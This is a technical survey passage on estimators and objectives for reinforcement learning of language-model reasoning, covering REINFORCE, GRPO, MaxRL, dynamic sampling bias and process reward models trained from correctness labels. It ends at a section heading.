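Davis and Recht work out what a trainer estimates from a finite number of samples per question, such as 16. Their result covers a broad class of methods in which a trace's weight depends only on its own label and on how many of the other samples passed. On average, any such method follows the gradient of some function of p. That function is p for REINFORCE and close to log p for averaging over the correct traces in a fixed-size group. If the trainer instead keeps sampling until it has a chosen number of correct traces, the estimate of the gradient of log p is unbiased, but the expected number of samples grows as 1/p.

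GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. Its average update is therefore ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. The weight on ∇p rises for hard questions, though less steeply than 1/p, and it also rises for very easy ones, so a question with p = 0.98 gets the same weight as one with p = 0.02.

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact target for averaging over correct traces in a group of N. If at least one trace passes, each passing trace is a draw from π₊, and their average score is ∇ log p on average. If none passes, the estimate is zero. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the average estimate is

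[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] ∇ log p.

With p = 0.02 and N = 16, the factor is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or 0.276. On average, the estimate is about 28% of the gradient of log p, because about 72% of groups contain no success. With p = 0.8, the factor is practically 1.

The formula can also be read as the exact gradient of a different objective. The log of the pass rate p equals the infinite series −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ/k, where (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. A group of N samples gives an unbiased gradient for the first N terms. With one sample, this is the gradient of the ordinary pass rate. Adding samples brings the objective closer to log p, whereas in REINFORCE the objective stays fixed and extra samples only reduce the variance of the gradient estimate.

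The practical version of the method, called MaxRL, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by that mean. It also skips groups without a success, which changes the target slightly by shortening the series to N − 1 terms.

The weight that each rule puts on the slope of a question's pass rate shows how far the targets differ:

| Rule | Weight on ∇p | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.8 | Hard weight ÷ easy weight |
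|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or pooling all survivors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large group | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 7.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Average over correct traces, N = 16 | [1 − (1 − p)¹⁶]/p | 13.8 | 1.25 | 11 |
| Exact gradient of log p | 1/p | 50 | 1.25 | 40 |

### Which target works better

Tajwar and colleagues regard log p as the natural objective because classifiers are normally trained to maximise the log-probability of the correct label. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. All of them rise with p, so for a single question they define the same problem, and a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would maximise them all. They compare arguing over GRPO and REINFORCE to arguing over which standard loss function is best for a classifier, since the answer varies by task.

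But real models have limited capacity and training time, so the weights can still matter. In one of Tajwar and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained on a practically unlimited supply of mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than a REINFORCE variant with 128. When a small language model trained repeatedly on the same GSM8K questions, MaxRL learned more slowly than the other methods at first but overtook them after about 30 passes through the data.

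The researchers also trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and tested each on four mathematics benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. With many attempts per question, it beat both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight comparisons.

Other work favours a milder emphasis on hard questions. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on competitive programming problems and varied which level of difficulty received the most weight. Accuracy and variety were both best when the update concentrated on questions with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.5. For the larger model, the best setting amounts to a constant weight on ∇p, the first row of the table. For the smaller one, a weight of 1 − p worked well, which gives the question at 0.02 about 5 times the weight of the one at 0.8. They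 conclude that updates from hard questions are more informative but noisier, and propose starting with hard questions and shifting towards medium ones as the model improves.

Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, attributes the noise to individual groups. When only 1 of a group's 16 traces passes, REINFORCE multiplies that trace's score by 1/16. Averaging over correct traces multiplies it by 1, so a single success moves the policy as far as 16 successes with the same average score would. Zheng constructs unbiased estimators for a family of weights, p^(−γ), where p is the pass rate. The objective is p when γ = 0 and log p when γ = 1. The mathematics does not establish one value of γ as best for every purpose, because the choice also depends on the evaluation metric, the variance and how readily each question's pass rate responds to training.

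### When imitation cannot reduce success

Russo proves that exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate, however far it moves the policy. The gradient alone cannot establish this, because it gives only the direction of a small step, while fine-tuning on successes takes many steps and could in principle overshoot.

The argument is short when there is a single decision, such as whether to reason carefully or guess. Let q be the success rate of an action, so that the average of q under the old policy is p. Success conditioning multiplies the probability of each action by q/p, which makes the new success rate the average of q² divided by p. Because the average of q² is p² plus the variance of q,

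new success rate = p + Var(q)/p.

The gain cannot be negative because the variance cannot be negative. In the example, q is 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.1 with probability 0.8, so its variance is 0.1024. The gain is 0.1024/0.26, or 0.39, which raises the success rate from 26% to 65%.

Russo calls Var(q)/p² the action-influence because it measures how much the choice of action affects success. In the example it is 1.51, so the success rate rises by 151%. This relative improvement equals the χ² divergence between the new and old policies, which measures how far the policy moves. The divergence is the average, under the old policy, of the squared relative change in each action's probability. Russo proves that a version of this identity holds at each decision in a sequence, with the direct benefit of changing that one decision in place of the total improvement.

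Success conditioning therefore solves a trust-region problem: it maximises the estimated improvement while limiting how far the policy may move. In most trust-region methods the developer sets the limit. Here the data determine it, because the limit is a χ² divergence equal to the action-influence. A χ² limit restricts how far the probability of a rare action can rise. Under a limit of 1, for instance, a probability of 1 in 10,000 can rise to only about 1%.

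Imitation is safe in this sense, but it sometimes achieves almost nothing. Russo's example is a two-armed bandit, a choice between a lever that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. A policy that pulls each equally often succeeds 50% of the time. The better lever accounts for 50.5% of those successes, so imitating them raises the success rate only to 50.005%, or 1% of the way to the best possible policy. The identity makes this failure easy to detect, because a policy that has hardly changed can't have improved much, and measuring the change requires no new labels.

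Russo left open what happens when a trainer repeats the procedure. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that, under mild conditions, the success rate converges to that of the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already took with some probability. Applying their formula to the careful-or-guess example gives:

| Rounds of exact imitation | Careful reasoning | Success rate |
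|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 69% | 65% |
| 2 | 95% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 90% |

Each round multiplies the odds of careful reasoning by 9, the ratio of the two success rates, so guesses soon become rare, though they never disappear completely. In the bandit, each round multiplies the odds of the better lever by only 1.02, so that lever takes 230 rounds to reach a 99% share.

Brun and Sun show that, for a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best success rate grows only as log(1/ε). For sequences of decisions in which later rewards count for less, their bound grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent can be very large. Reward-weighted regression, which uses the same update, had already been proved to converge, but that proof did not give the number of rounds needed before fast convergence began. If the starting policy gives a method zero probability,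 no number of rounds can introduce it.

### Where the guarantees break

These theorems apply when a model exactly imitates a known distribution and is judged by the same criterion that defined success. Actual training falls short of these conditions in several ways.

The first fine-tuning step on one question's kept traces follows ∇p/p exactly. After that step, the policy has changed, but the traces still come from the old one. Russo points out that they are then stale for estimating the new policy's gradient, but are still valid samples from the old policy's success-conditioned distribution. REINFORCE avoids the problem by drawing new traces after every step.

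Old traces still give some assurance. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the new policy's pass rate from the fact that u ≥ 1 + log u for any positive u. Here u is the factor by which training has changed a trace's probability. Averaging over traces from the old policy gives

new pass rate ≥ p × (1 + g),

where g is the average increase in the log-probability of the old policy's correct traces. If p = 0.26 and g = 0.5, the new pass rate on that question is at least 39%.

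*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the one that supplied the samples. With exact imitation, g = log(1/p) and the true pass rate is 100%, but the bound guarantees only 61% when p = 0.26 and 10% when p = 0.02.

Training on old failed traces is riskier than training on old correct ones, because the trainer can keep lowering a failed trace's log-probability without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) observes that dropping failures puts an upper limit on the objective, which makes methods like STaR stable even on old data.

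A small sample can misrepresent π₊ badly. With four traces per question in the careful-or-guess example, 30% of questions have no correct trace, and in another 15% every correct trace is a guess. The proportions are right on average over many questions, but that doesn't help a model that memorises individual traces. Phan and colleagues saw signs of this memorisation when they ran STaR on BIG-Bench Hard, where most tasks had only 150 training questions. On 19 of the 27 tasks, the model eventually reproduced its training traces almost perfectly, so the next round was likely to generate the same traces again.

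**Approximate fitting.** Russo also bounds the effect of an imperfect fit. For text generation, the fitted policy's success rate differs from that of exact imitation by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the extra loss per trace, measured as the average shortfall in the log-probability of successful traces. If the extra loss is 0.02, the two success rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. But the loss adds up over every token, so for a trace of 10,000 tokens, the bound guarantees this only if the average extra loss is at most two millionths per token. At one ten-thousandth per token, the bound allows a difference of 71 points. The bound applies only to the questions that supplied the traces, not to new ones.

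Success conditioning improves whatever the filter selects for, even if that differs from the true goal. Suppose a checking program accepts answers within such a wide tolerance that guesses pass 95% of the time and careful reasoning passes 90% of the time. Imitating the accepted answers then shifts the policy slightly towards guessing, and its true success rate falls from 26% to 25.3%.

Russo gives a formula for such cases. The immediate gain from conditioning on a proxy, divided by the gain from conditioning on the true goal, equals the correlation between the two criteria across actions, multiplied by the square root of the ratio of their action-influences. In the tolerance example the correlation is −1, but the harm is small because the proxy hardly distinguishes the two methods, and it would be far greater if the proxy strongly favored the worse one.

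The formula also allows a proxy to do better than the true criterion. Russo simulates a choice among 100 levers with graded payouts. One reliably pays about 0.9, and the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. Counting only fairly high payouts as successes picks out the reliable lever faster than conditioning on the payout itself. If the threshold is too high, the filter favors the volatile levers because they sometimes pay close to 1, and the average payout falls.

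## Dropping questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong

GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, because every advantage is zero. Researchers call such a group degenerate. It takes as much compute to generate as any other group, and all-correct groups become more common as the policy improves.

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a variant of GRPO, introduced a procedure called dynamic sampling to replace discarded questions. The trainer samples 16 traces for each question, checks them and discards the question if all or none pass. It then draws new questions until the batch contains 512 questions with both passing and failing traces. Adding this step to a 32-billion-parameter model's training raised its score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the changes in DAPO. The researchers added the changes one after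 another, so the gain might have been different in another order.

The procedure needs many more samples. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), on a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating 3 to 9 times as many per batch. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training a model to write database queries, describes drawing 12 candidate questions for every place in the batch. But Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed, because a few very long traces determine how long generation takes and the model needed fewer training steps.

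Dynamic sampling does not always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), it made each step take over 25% longer, and after about step 75 the model improved less than one trained without it. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct answers from a group and leave only inferior ones. That cannot be right for dynamic sampling as described above, which discards only whole groups.

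### The pass rate in surviving groups

Discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong changes the average of those that remain. Suppose a question has a pass rate of 0.2 and the trainer samples four answers. The table lists each possible result, with the advantage before any division by the standard deviation.

| Correct answers | Probability | Observed pass rate | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
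|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 41.0% | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 1 | 0 | – |

About 59% of groups survive. Their mean observed pass rate is (0.2 − 0.0016)/0.5888, or about 0.34, because the filter removes many groups with no correct answers and hardly any with four correct answers. A correct answer scores 0.66 above this average baseline, compared with 0.80 above the true pass rate.

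*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the direction of the error depends on the true pass rate p. The paper defines the true advantage as the reward minus p. In groups that are not dropped, the estimated advantage is on average too low when p is below one half, too high when p is above one half, and correct when p is one half.

They also calculate that, if all pass rates are equally likely and groups have two to eight traces, the estimated advantage is too low in more than 63% of surviving groups from questions with a pass rate p below 0.5, and in more than 78% of those with p below 0.25. When p is below 1/G, where G is the group size, it is always too low, because a surviving group has at least one success and its observed pass rate is therefore at least 1/G. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias, and a similar bias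 can arise with graded rewards.

The average error is at most 1/G, and it shrinks quickly as groups grow unless p is close to 0 or 1. With p = 0.2 and 16 traces instead of four, the mean observed pass rate in surviving groups is 0.206, an error of about 0.006.

Yang and colleagues limit their claim to surviving groups and state that the baseline is unbiased before selection. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *CoRPO*. A single group's mean can be too high or too low, but it averages p over all possible groups.

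### How selection changes the two kinds of answer

The exact formula that Yang and colleagues derive gives an average advantage of 0.605 for correct answers in surviving groups. This is lower than the figure of 0.66, which is one minus the average baseline, because correct answers are more common in groups with high observed pass rates, where each one has a smaller advantage.

The average advantage of a correct answer is 0.605 rather than 0.80 mainly because each answer counts toward the group mean that the trainer subtracts from its reward. This multiplies the average advantage by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. With groups of four, a correct answer's average advantage falls from 0.80 to 0.60 before the trainer discards any questions. Selection then raises it slightly, to 0.605, but roughly doubles the average penalty for wrong answers, from 0.15 to 0.31.

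In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this asymmetry holds in general. Dynamic sampling multiplies the average advantage of correct answers by 1/(1 − pᴳ⁻¹) and that of wrong answers by 1/(1 − (1 − p)ᴳ⁻¹). On hard questions, the first factor stays close to 1 while the second can become very large. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of making full use of its rare correct ones.

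The theorem is right, but it does not imply that conclusion. The advantages in every group add up to zero, so correct and wrong answers get equal total weight, and discarding other groups cannot change that. The average penalty grows only because the discarded all-wrong groups contained many wrong answers with zero penalty.

### Whether selection biases the gradient

The gradient depends on advantages multiplied by scores, so a bias in the average advantage need not bias the gradient. Take the target to be ∇p, the slope of the pass rate, and leave out the division by the standard deviation. The other answers' rewards are independent of a given answer, so subtracting them has no effect on average. The answer's own reward makes up 1/G of the group mean, and subtracting it removes 1/G of the gradient. The average over all groups is therefore

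((G − 1)/G) ∇p,

or three quarters of the true gradient for groups of four. The factor is the same for every question, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it. Degenerate groups are already in this average, as zeros.

The toy policy with two outputs gives the same result. When p = 0.2, the slope of its pass rate is p(1 − p) = 0.16. Groups with one, two and three correct answers produce steps of 0.1875, 0.25 and 0.1875. Weighted by the probabilities in the table, and counting zero for groups that are all right or all wrong, the steps average 0.12, which is three quarters of the slope.

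Averaging over only the groups that are kept divides each question's gradient by the probability that its group is kept, P(S) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the probability that a sampled answer is right and G is the number of answers sampled per question. Whether this changes the relative weight of the questions depends on how the trainer replaces the dropped groups.

DAPO's dynamic sampling replaces questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong with new questions. In groups of four, a question with a 20% chance of a correct answer survives 59% of the time, and one with a 5% chance survives 19% of the time. The second question appears in the batch less often, but leaving out its zero-gradient groups raises its average gradient per group by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. If the dataset contains equal numbers of both kinds, dynamic sampling multiplies the average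 contribution of each by 2.6. Apart from details such as limits on the size of an update, the average direction of the update stays the same. The update is larger and less noisy because the batch contains more useful groups.

The same reasoning applies when a developer trains on several kinds of task at once. According to *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), a task's share of the surviving groups is proportional to its intended share multiplied by the fraction of its groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The actual mix of tasks can therefore differ from the planned one and change during training. But the mix of useful groups would be much the same without the filter, because the groups it discards contribute no reward gradient.

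Resampling the same question until a group contains both right and wrong answers changes the questions' relative weights in training. Every question then gets a place in the batch, so each question's weight is divided by P(S), the probability of drawing such a mixed group, and nothing cancels that division.

| Pass rate | Groups of four that survive | Weight after resampling, 1/P(S) |
|---|---|---|
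| 0.05 | 18.5% | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 58.9% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 58.9% | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 18.5% | 5.4 |

Compared with the gradient of the average pass rate, this biases the update towards very hard and very easy questions. On hard questions, where successes are rare, the weight is close to 1/(Gp), so the update approximately follows the gradient of log p. This may suit a developer who wants to maximise log p.

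There are good reasons to draw more samples for hard questions. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes degenerate groups as an artefact of taking too few samples and warns that a model may never learn difficult questions if the trainer keeps discarding them. With p = 0.05, four samples all fail 81% of the time, but 64 all fail less than 4% of the time. When a question's first few samples all fail, *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws about 20 more at a higher temperature and trains only on the correct ones. This discards over 95% of the extra samples and gives hard questions more weight.

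### Two proposed corrections

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called history-aware adaptive difficulty weighting (HA-DW). It keeps a running estimate of the model's overall pass rate and compares each group with it. In groups that score below the estimate, HA-DW increases the advantages of correct answers and reduces the penalties for wrong ones. It does the reverse in groups that score above the estimate. The adjustment grows exponentially with the distance from the estimate.

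Adding HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and a third algorithm, GSPO, raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks in all nine comparisons, which covered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 2.9 points. With Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, GRPO's average rose from 49.6% to 52.5% and DAPO's from 50.7% to 53.4%. In a separate test with the 4-billion-parameter model, HA-DW raised the score on the hardest levels of MATH-500 by 3.4 points, while scores on easier levels were similar with and without it.

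Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable scaling constant brings the average advantage closer to its target. The benchmark gains are weaker evidence that this bias was the problem, because HA-DW also changes how much weight each question gets. If the model's overall pass rate is one half and groups are large, HA-DW raises the weight of questions with pass rates of 0.2 and 0.8 both by 23%, before the scaling constant is applied. That change in weight might improve scores even if there were no bias to correct.

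Gan and colleagues make a simpler change. Their method, DA3PO, doubles the advantage of each correct answer when fewer than half the answers in its group are correct. It beat the best of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO by about 5 points on average over seven mathematics benchmarks, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Doubling only the positive advantages breaks the balance within each group and shifts the training objective towards success on hard questions. The result supports that emphasis, but does not show that dynamic sampling had distorted the gradient.

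### Training on successes alone

If questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong add little to training, and most other wrong answers add little too, then training on correct answers alone should work nearly as well as GRPO. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* with RAFT, which repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning in rounds. Each round samples four answers to each of 1,024 questions from the current model and trains it on the correct ones. An improved version, RAFT++, also corrects for how far the model has moved from the version that generated the answers, and limits the size of each update.

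The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks. The last row is a new variant that discards degenerate groups from REINFORCE.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models. It learned faster at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, when its outputs had become much less varied. Xiong and colleagues infer that wrong answers help mainly because they keep the policy exploring.

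To find out why GRPO beat REINFORCE, researchers changed one component of the algorithm at a time while training the Llama model. Discarding questions with only wrong answers improved training reward the most. Discarding questions with only correct answers did little, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. They concluded that most of GRPO's advantage comes from ignoring questions with only wrong answers.

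Groups whose answers are all right or all wrong contribute nothing to the gradient in GRPO, but they do contribute in the paper's version of REINFORCE, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no baseline. The average gradient is then 2∇p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. For groups of four at p = 0.2, the all-wrong groups supply about a quarter of this gradient. Removing them therefore biases the gradient and takes the most weight from hard questions. The improvement suggests that the reduction in noise outweighed the lost signal.

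In the same experiment, subtracting the group mean from each reward also removed the reward signal from all-wrong groups. This did not improve the training reward, and it moved the policy further from the starting model. Ignoring all-wrong groups therefore does not fully explain GRPO's advantage, and the way GRPO weights answers in mixed groups must matter too.

### One success among sixteen

In mixed groups, GRPO can give a single lucky answer a large effect. When it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a correct answer's advantage is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers. A single correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1.

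*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcing a rare correct answer is useful when it came from good reasoning and harmful when it came from a guess. On a question with four options, a model that reasons successfully 10% of the time and otherwise guesses at random has a pass rate of 32.5%. More than two thirds of its correct answers are guesses, and GRPO gives them the same weight as correct answers reached by reasoning in the same group.

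The problem is smaller for such questions than the factor of 3.87 suggests. A policy that only guesses among four options gets exactly one of 16 answers right about 5% of the time. It averages four correct answers, and in a group with four, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73. The weight also applies to each answer separately, so the eight correct answers in an evenly split group have a combined weight of 8, about twice that of the lone success.

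Guessing can matter outside multiple-choice tests. Wang, Basu and colleagues classified 56% of the problems in a MATH training set as having answers from a small range, such as whole numbers between −10 and 10. Always answering "2" would score 2.7%.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct answer the same weight and scales the penalties for wrong answers to balance the rewards within each group. It raised a half-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks from 34.2% to 36.6%. Accuracy rose by about 6 points on two multiple-choice tests, SAT-Math and AQuA, but fell from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1 point on average. The researchers did not measure how much the model's reasoning improved, so the scores do not establish that it guessed less.

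SignBalance also changes the target. In large groups its average update is proportional to ∇p/(1 − p), so a question with p = 0.8 gets four times the weight of one with p = 0.2. DA3PO shifts weight towards hard questions and SignBalance towards easy ones, yet both scored higher on average than GRPO in their developers' tests. A higher benchmark score after reweighting is therefore poor evidence that the original weights were biased.

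## Reward models trained on correctness labels

Developers use reward models to choose among sampled solutions, guide a search or supply rewards for further training. A reward model trained on correctness labels can have scores that estimate any of three things. Answer correctness is the chance that a complete trace has the right final answer. The value of a partial trace is the chance that it will end in the right answer if a given model finishes it. Validity applies to a single step, and means that the step is true and follows from what came before, regardless of what comes later.

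The pencil question shows how validity, value and answer correctness differ. The line "7 × 12 = 74" is invalid. Its value would be 0.1 if a model continuing from it reached the correct answer one time in ten, either by correcting the error or by making a second error that cancels it. Trace 4 contains this line but still has an answer correctness of 1.

### Outcome reward models

An outcome reward model estimates answer correctness. It is a network that outputs a number R between 0 and 1 for each trace, and its training minimises the loss

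−[r log R + (1 − r) log(1 − R)],

where r is the label. Suppose the network cannot tell certain traces apart, and a share m of them passed. Their average loss is lowest when R = m, so with enough data the score settles at the pass rate among traces that look alike to the network. It is then unbiased for answer correctness on the mix of traces that supplied the labels. Another policy may write similar-looking traces that pass more or less often, in which case the score no longer fits.

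Trace 4 enters the training set with a label of 1, so the reward model learns to give it a high score. The quality of its reasoning affects the score only to the extent that it helps predict the label.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares outcome reward models with process reward models, which score individual steps. Each model picked one of 128 sampled solutions to every problem in MATH-500. In tests with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the outcome reward model picked a correct solution for 49.2% of problems and a standard process reward model for 54.6%. The most common answer was correct for 44.8%. At least one of the 128 solutions was correct for 90.2% of problems, so both models missed most of the possible improvement over choosing the most common answer.

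### Monte Carlo step labels

Process reward models need labels for steps, and paying people to grade every step is expensive. Final answers can supply a substitute. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, describe the usual procedure, which Math-Shepherd and other earlier projects introduced:

1. Cut a trace off after step t.
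2. Have a language model, the completer, finish it N times.
3. Check the N final answers and count the correct ones, M.
4. Label step t with M/N, or turn the count into a yes or no.

Each of the N completions succeeds independently with probability V, the value of the partial trace, so the number of successes, M, follows a binomial distribution. The variance of M/N is V(1 − V)/N. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that M/N is an unbiased estimate of V and that no other unbiased estimate from the same completions has a lower variance. The remaining error is sampling noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.18 with eight completions and a value of 0.5.

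Combining the counts of correct completions from neighbouring steps reduces the noise in a step's estimated value. If the completer also writes the next step, the value of a partial trace equals the average value after that step, so a weighted average of the two counts is still unbiased. In a simulation, this cut the variance about as much as raising the number of completions per step from 8 to 10. On MATH-500, it improved the choice among 32 solutions by 2.2 points.

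An unbiased estimate of a step's value, the chance that a completion from it reaches the correct answer, can still be a badly biased estimate of the step's validity. The line "7 × 12 = 74" is wrong, so its validity is 0, but its value is 0.1. A sound first step on a hard question has a validity of 1, but its value might be 0.3 because the completer usually fails later. Sampling more completions brings the estimates closer to 0.1 and 0.3, not to 0 and 1.

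Converting the count to a yes-or-no label does not remove this bias. A common rule accepts a step if at least one of N completions succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − V)ᴺ. For a step with value V = 0.1 and N = 8 completions, this probability is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The table shows how often different rules accept a step.

| Value of the step | At least 1 success in 8 | At least 1 success in 32 | At least 4 successes in 8 |
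|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 97% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 94% | over 99.9% | 19% |
| 0.8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Extra sampling makes the one-success rule more lenient because the completer has more chances to rescue a bad step. The stricter rule in the last column almost always rejects the rescued error, but in 81% of cases it also rejects the sound step with a value of 0.3.

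Sun, Du and colleagues propose a threshold that adjusts for the difficulty of the question. They divide the estimated chance of success after a step by the chance when starting from the question alone, and accept the step if the ratio exceeds 0.5. A step with an estimated 10% chance of success is therefore accepted on a question that the completer solves 10% of the time, but rejected on one that it solves 40% of the time. They trained a process reward model on 50,000 steps labelled this way and used it to choose among 128 solutions by Gemma2-2B. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 38.0%, compared with 34.6% for a reward model trained on the much larger Math-Shepherd dataset and 35.8% for one trained on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 steps labelled by people.

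The ratio still compares two success rates. If the completer solves a question 95% of the time from the start and 60% of the time after a step with an error, the ratio is 0.63 and the step passes.

### Removing rescued errors from the labels

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, try to correct the labels directly. They generated 128,000 traces, containing about a million steps in total, and labelled each step by the one-success rule with eight completions. They then used a language model to find successful completions in which a later step explicitly corrected the step being labelled, and counted those completions as failures.

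With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised agreement with human step labels for all seven completers tested, from 61.0–66.5% to 66.7–69.3%. The resulting labels still differed from the human labels on almost a third of steps. One reason may be that the judge looks for explicit corrections. It would find none in trace 4, where the second error silently cancels the first.

Sound steps remain mislabelled when the completer failed to finish the solution from them, because a failed completion does not show where the error occurred. To fix these labels, Xie and colleagues train a process reward model on the corrected labels and compare its predictions with them. Where the two differ by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with the prediction and start training again. The procedure assumes that when the two differ this much, the label is wrong more often than the prediction.

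The resulting model was tested on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing among 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One success in eight | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing rescued errors | 44.3 | 74.7% |
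| After also revising labels during training | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The last column is an average over four mathematics benchmarks. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%, so even with a large improvement in locating errors, the model only matched a method that needs no reward model. Xie and colleagues did not use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Learning step scores from final answers

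A developer can also train a model to locate errors without using completions. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that a trace is correct exactly when every step is correct. Their model estimates the probability p that each partial trace already contains an error. They train it so that a weighted average of these probabilities predicts whether the final answer is wrong. The weights are proportional to exp(p/α), so partial traces with higher p get more weight, especially when α is small. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.52 when α = 1 and 0.87 when α = 0.2.

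When Jia and colleagues used only the largest probability, the most literal application of the assumption, the model degenerated into an outcome reward model, with meaningful scores only at the end of a trace. The weighted average gives every step some influence. The model trained with it reached an F1 score of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for one trained with Monte Carlo labels on the same traces and from the same 7-billion-parameter starting model.

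Jia and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α and under a mild condition on the data, only the correct step labels minimise the loss. They acknowledge that traces like trace 4 break the proof's assumption about final answers. Because that trace's answer passes, the model is trained to treat "7 × 12 = 74" as containing no error. In a separate experiment, they derived the trace labels from human step labels, so that the assumption held by construction. The resulting model nearly matched one trained on the step labels. Violations of the assumption may therefore reduce performance more than the lack of step labels does.

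Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption. Their model estimates h, the probability that a step is wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The product of 1 − h over all steps is the probability that the trace ends correctly. For example, if each of five steps has h = 0.05, the product is 0.77. Training on a trace with a correct final answer lowers h at every step, including any invalid ones.

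Errors that a later step repairs fit neither scheme well. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, give each step two probabilities: that it breaks sound reasoning, and that it repairs an earlier error. Write g for the probability that the reasoning is sound before the step. Afterwards it is

g × (1 − break) + (1 − g) × repair.

If the line "7 × 12 = 74" has a break probability of 0.95, it lowers g from 1 to 0.05. If the next line corrects the product, with a break probability of 0 and a repair probability of 0.9, g rises to about 0.91. The trace then ends well, but the earlier line's score stays low.

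This model can learn from human labels on steps, from labels on whole traces, or from both, so researchers can use it to test what a model learns from each kind of label.

| Labels used in training | Choosing among complete solutions | Guiding a search | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 | 59.8% |
| Whole traces only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 | 61.6% |
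| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 | 65.4% |

With labels only on whole traces and none on steps, the model was only slightly worse at choosing a solution, which depends on whether the answer is correct, but it lost 9.6 points at finding errors, which depends on whether the reasoning is valid. A language model had already filtered the dataset of trace labels for reliability, so labels from raw answer checks might do worse.

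The last column shows results from training a policy with GRPO, using step scores only on questions where every sampled answer failed. Plain GRPO reached 63.0%. Of six other process reward models, four led to a lower score than plain GRPO, and two improved on it by 0.3 points or less.

### False positives and false negatives

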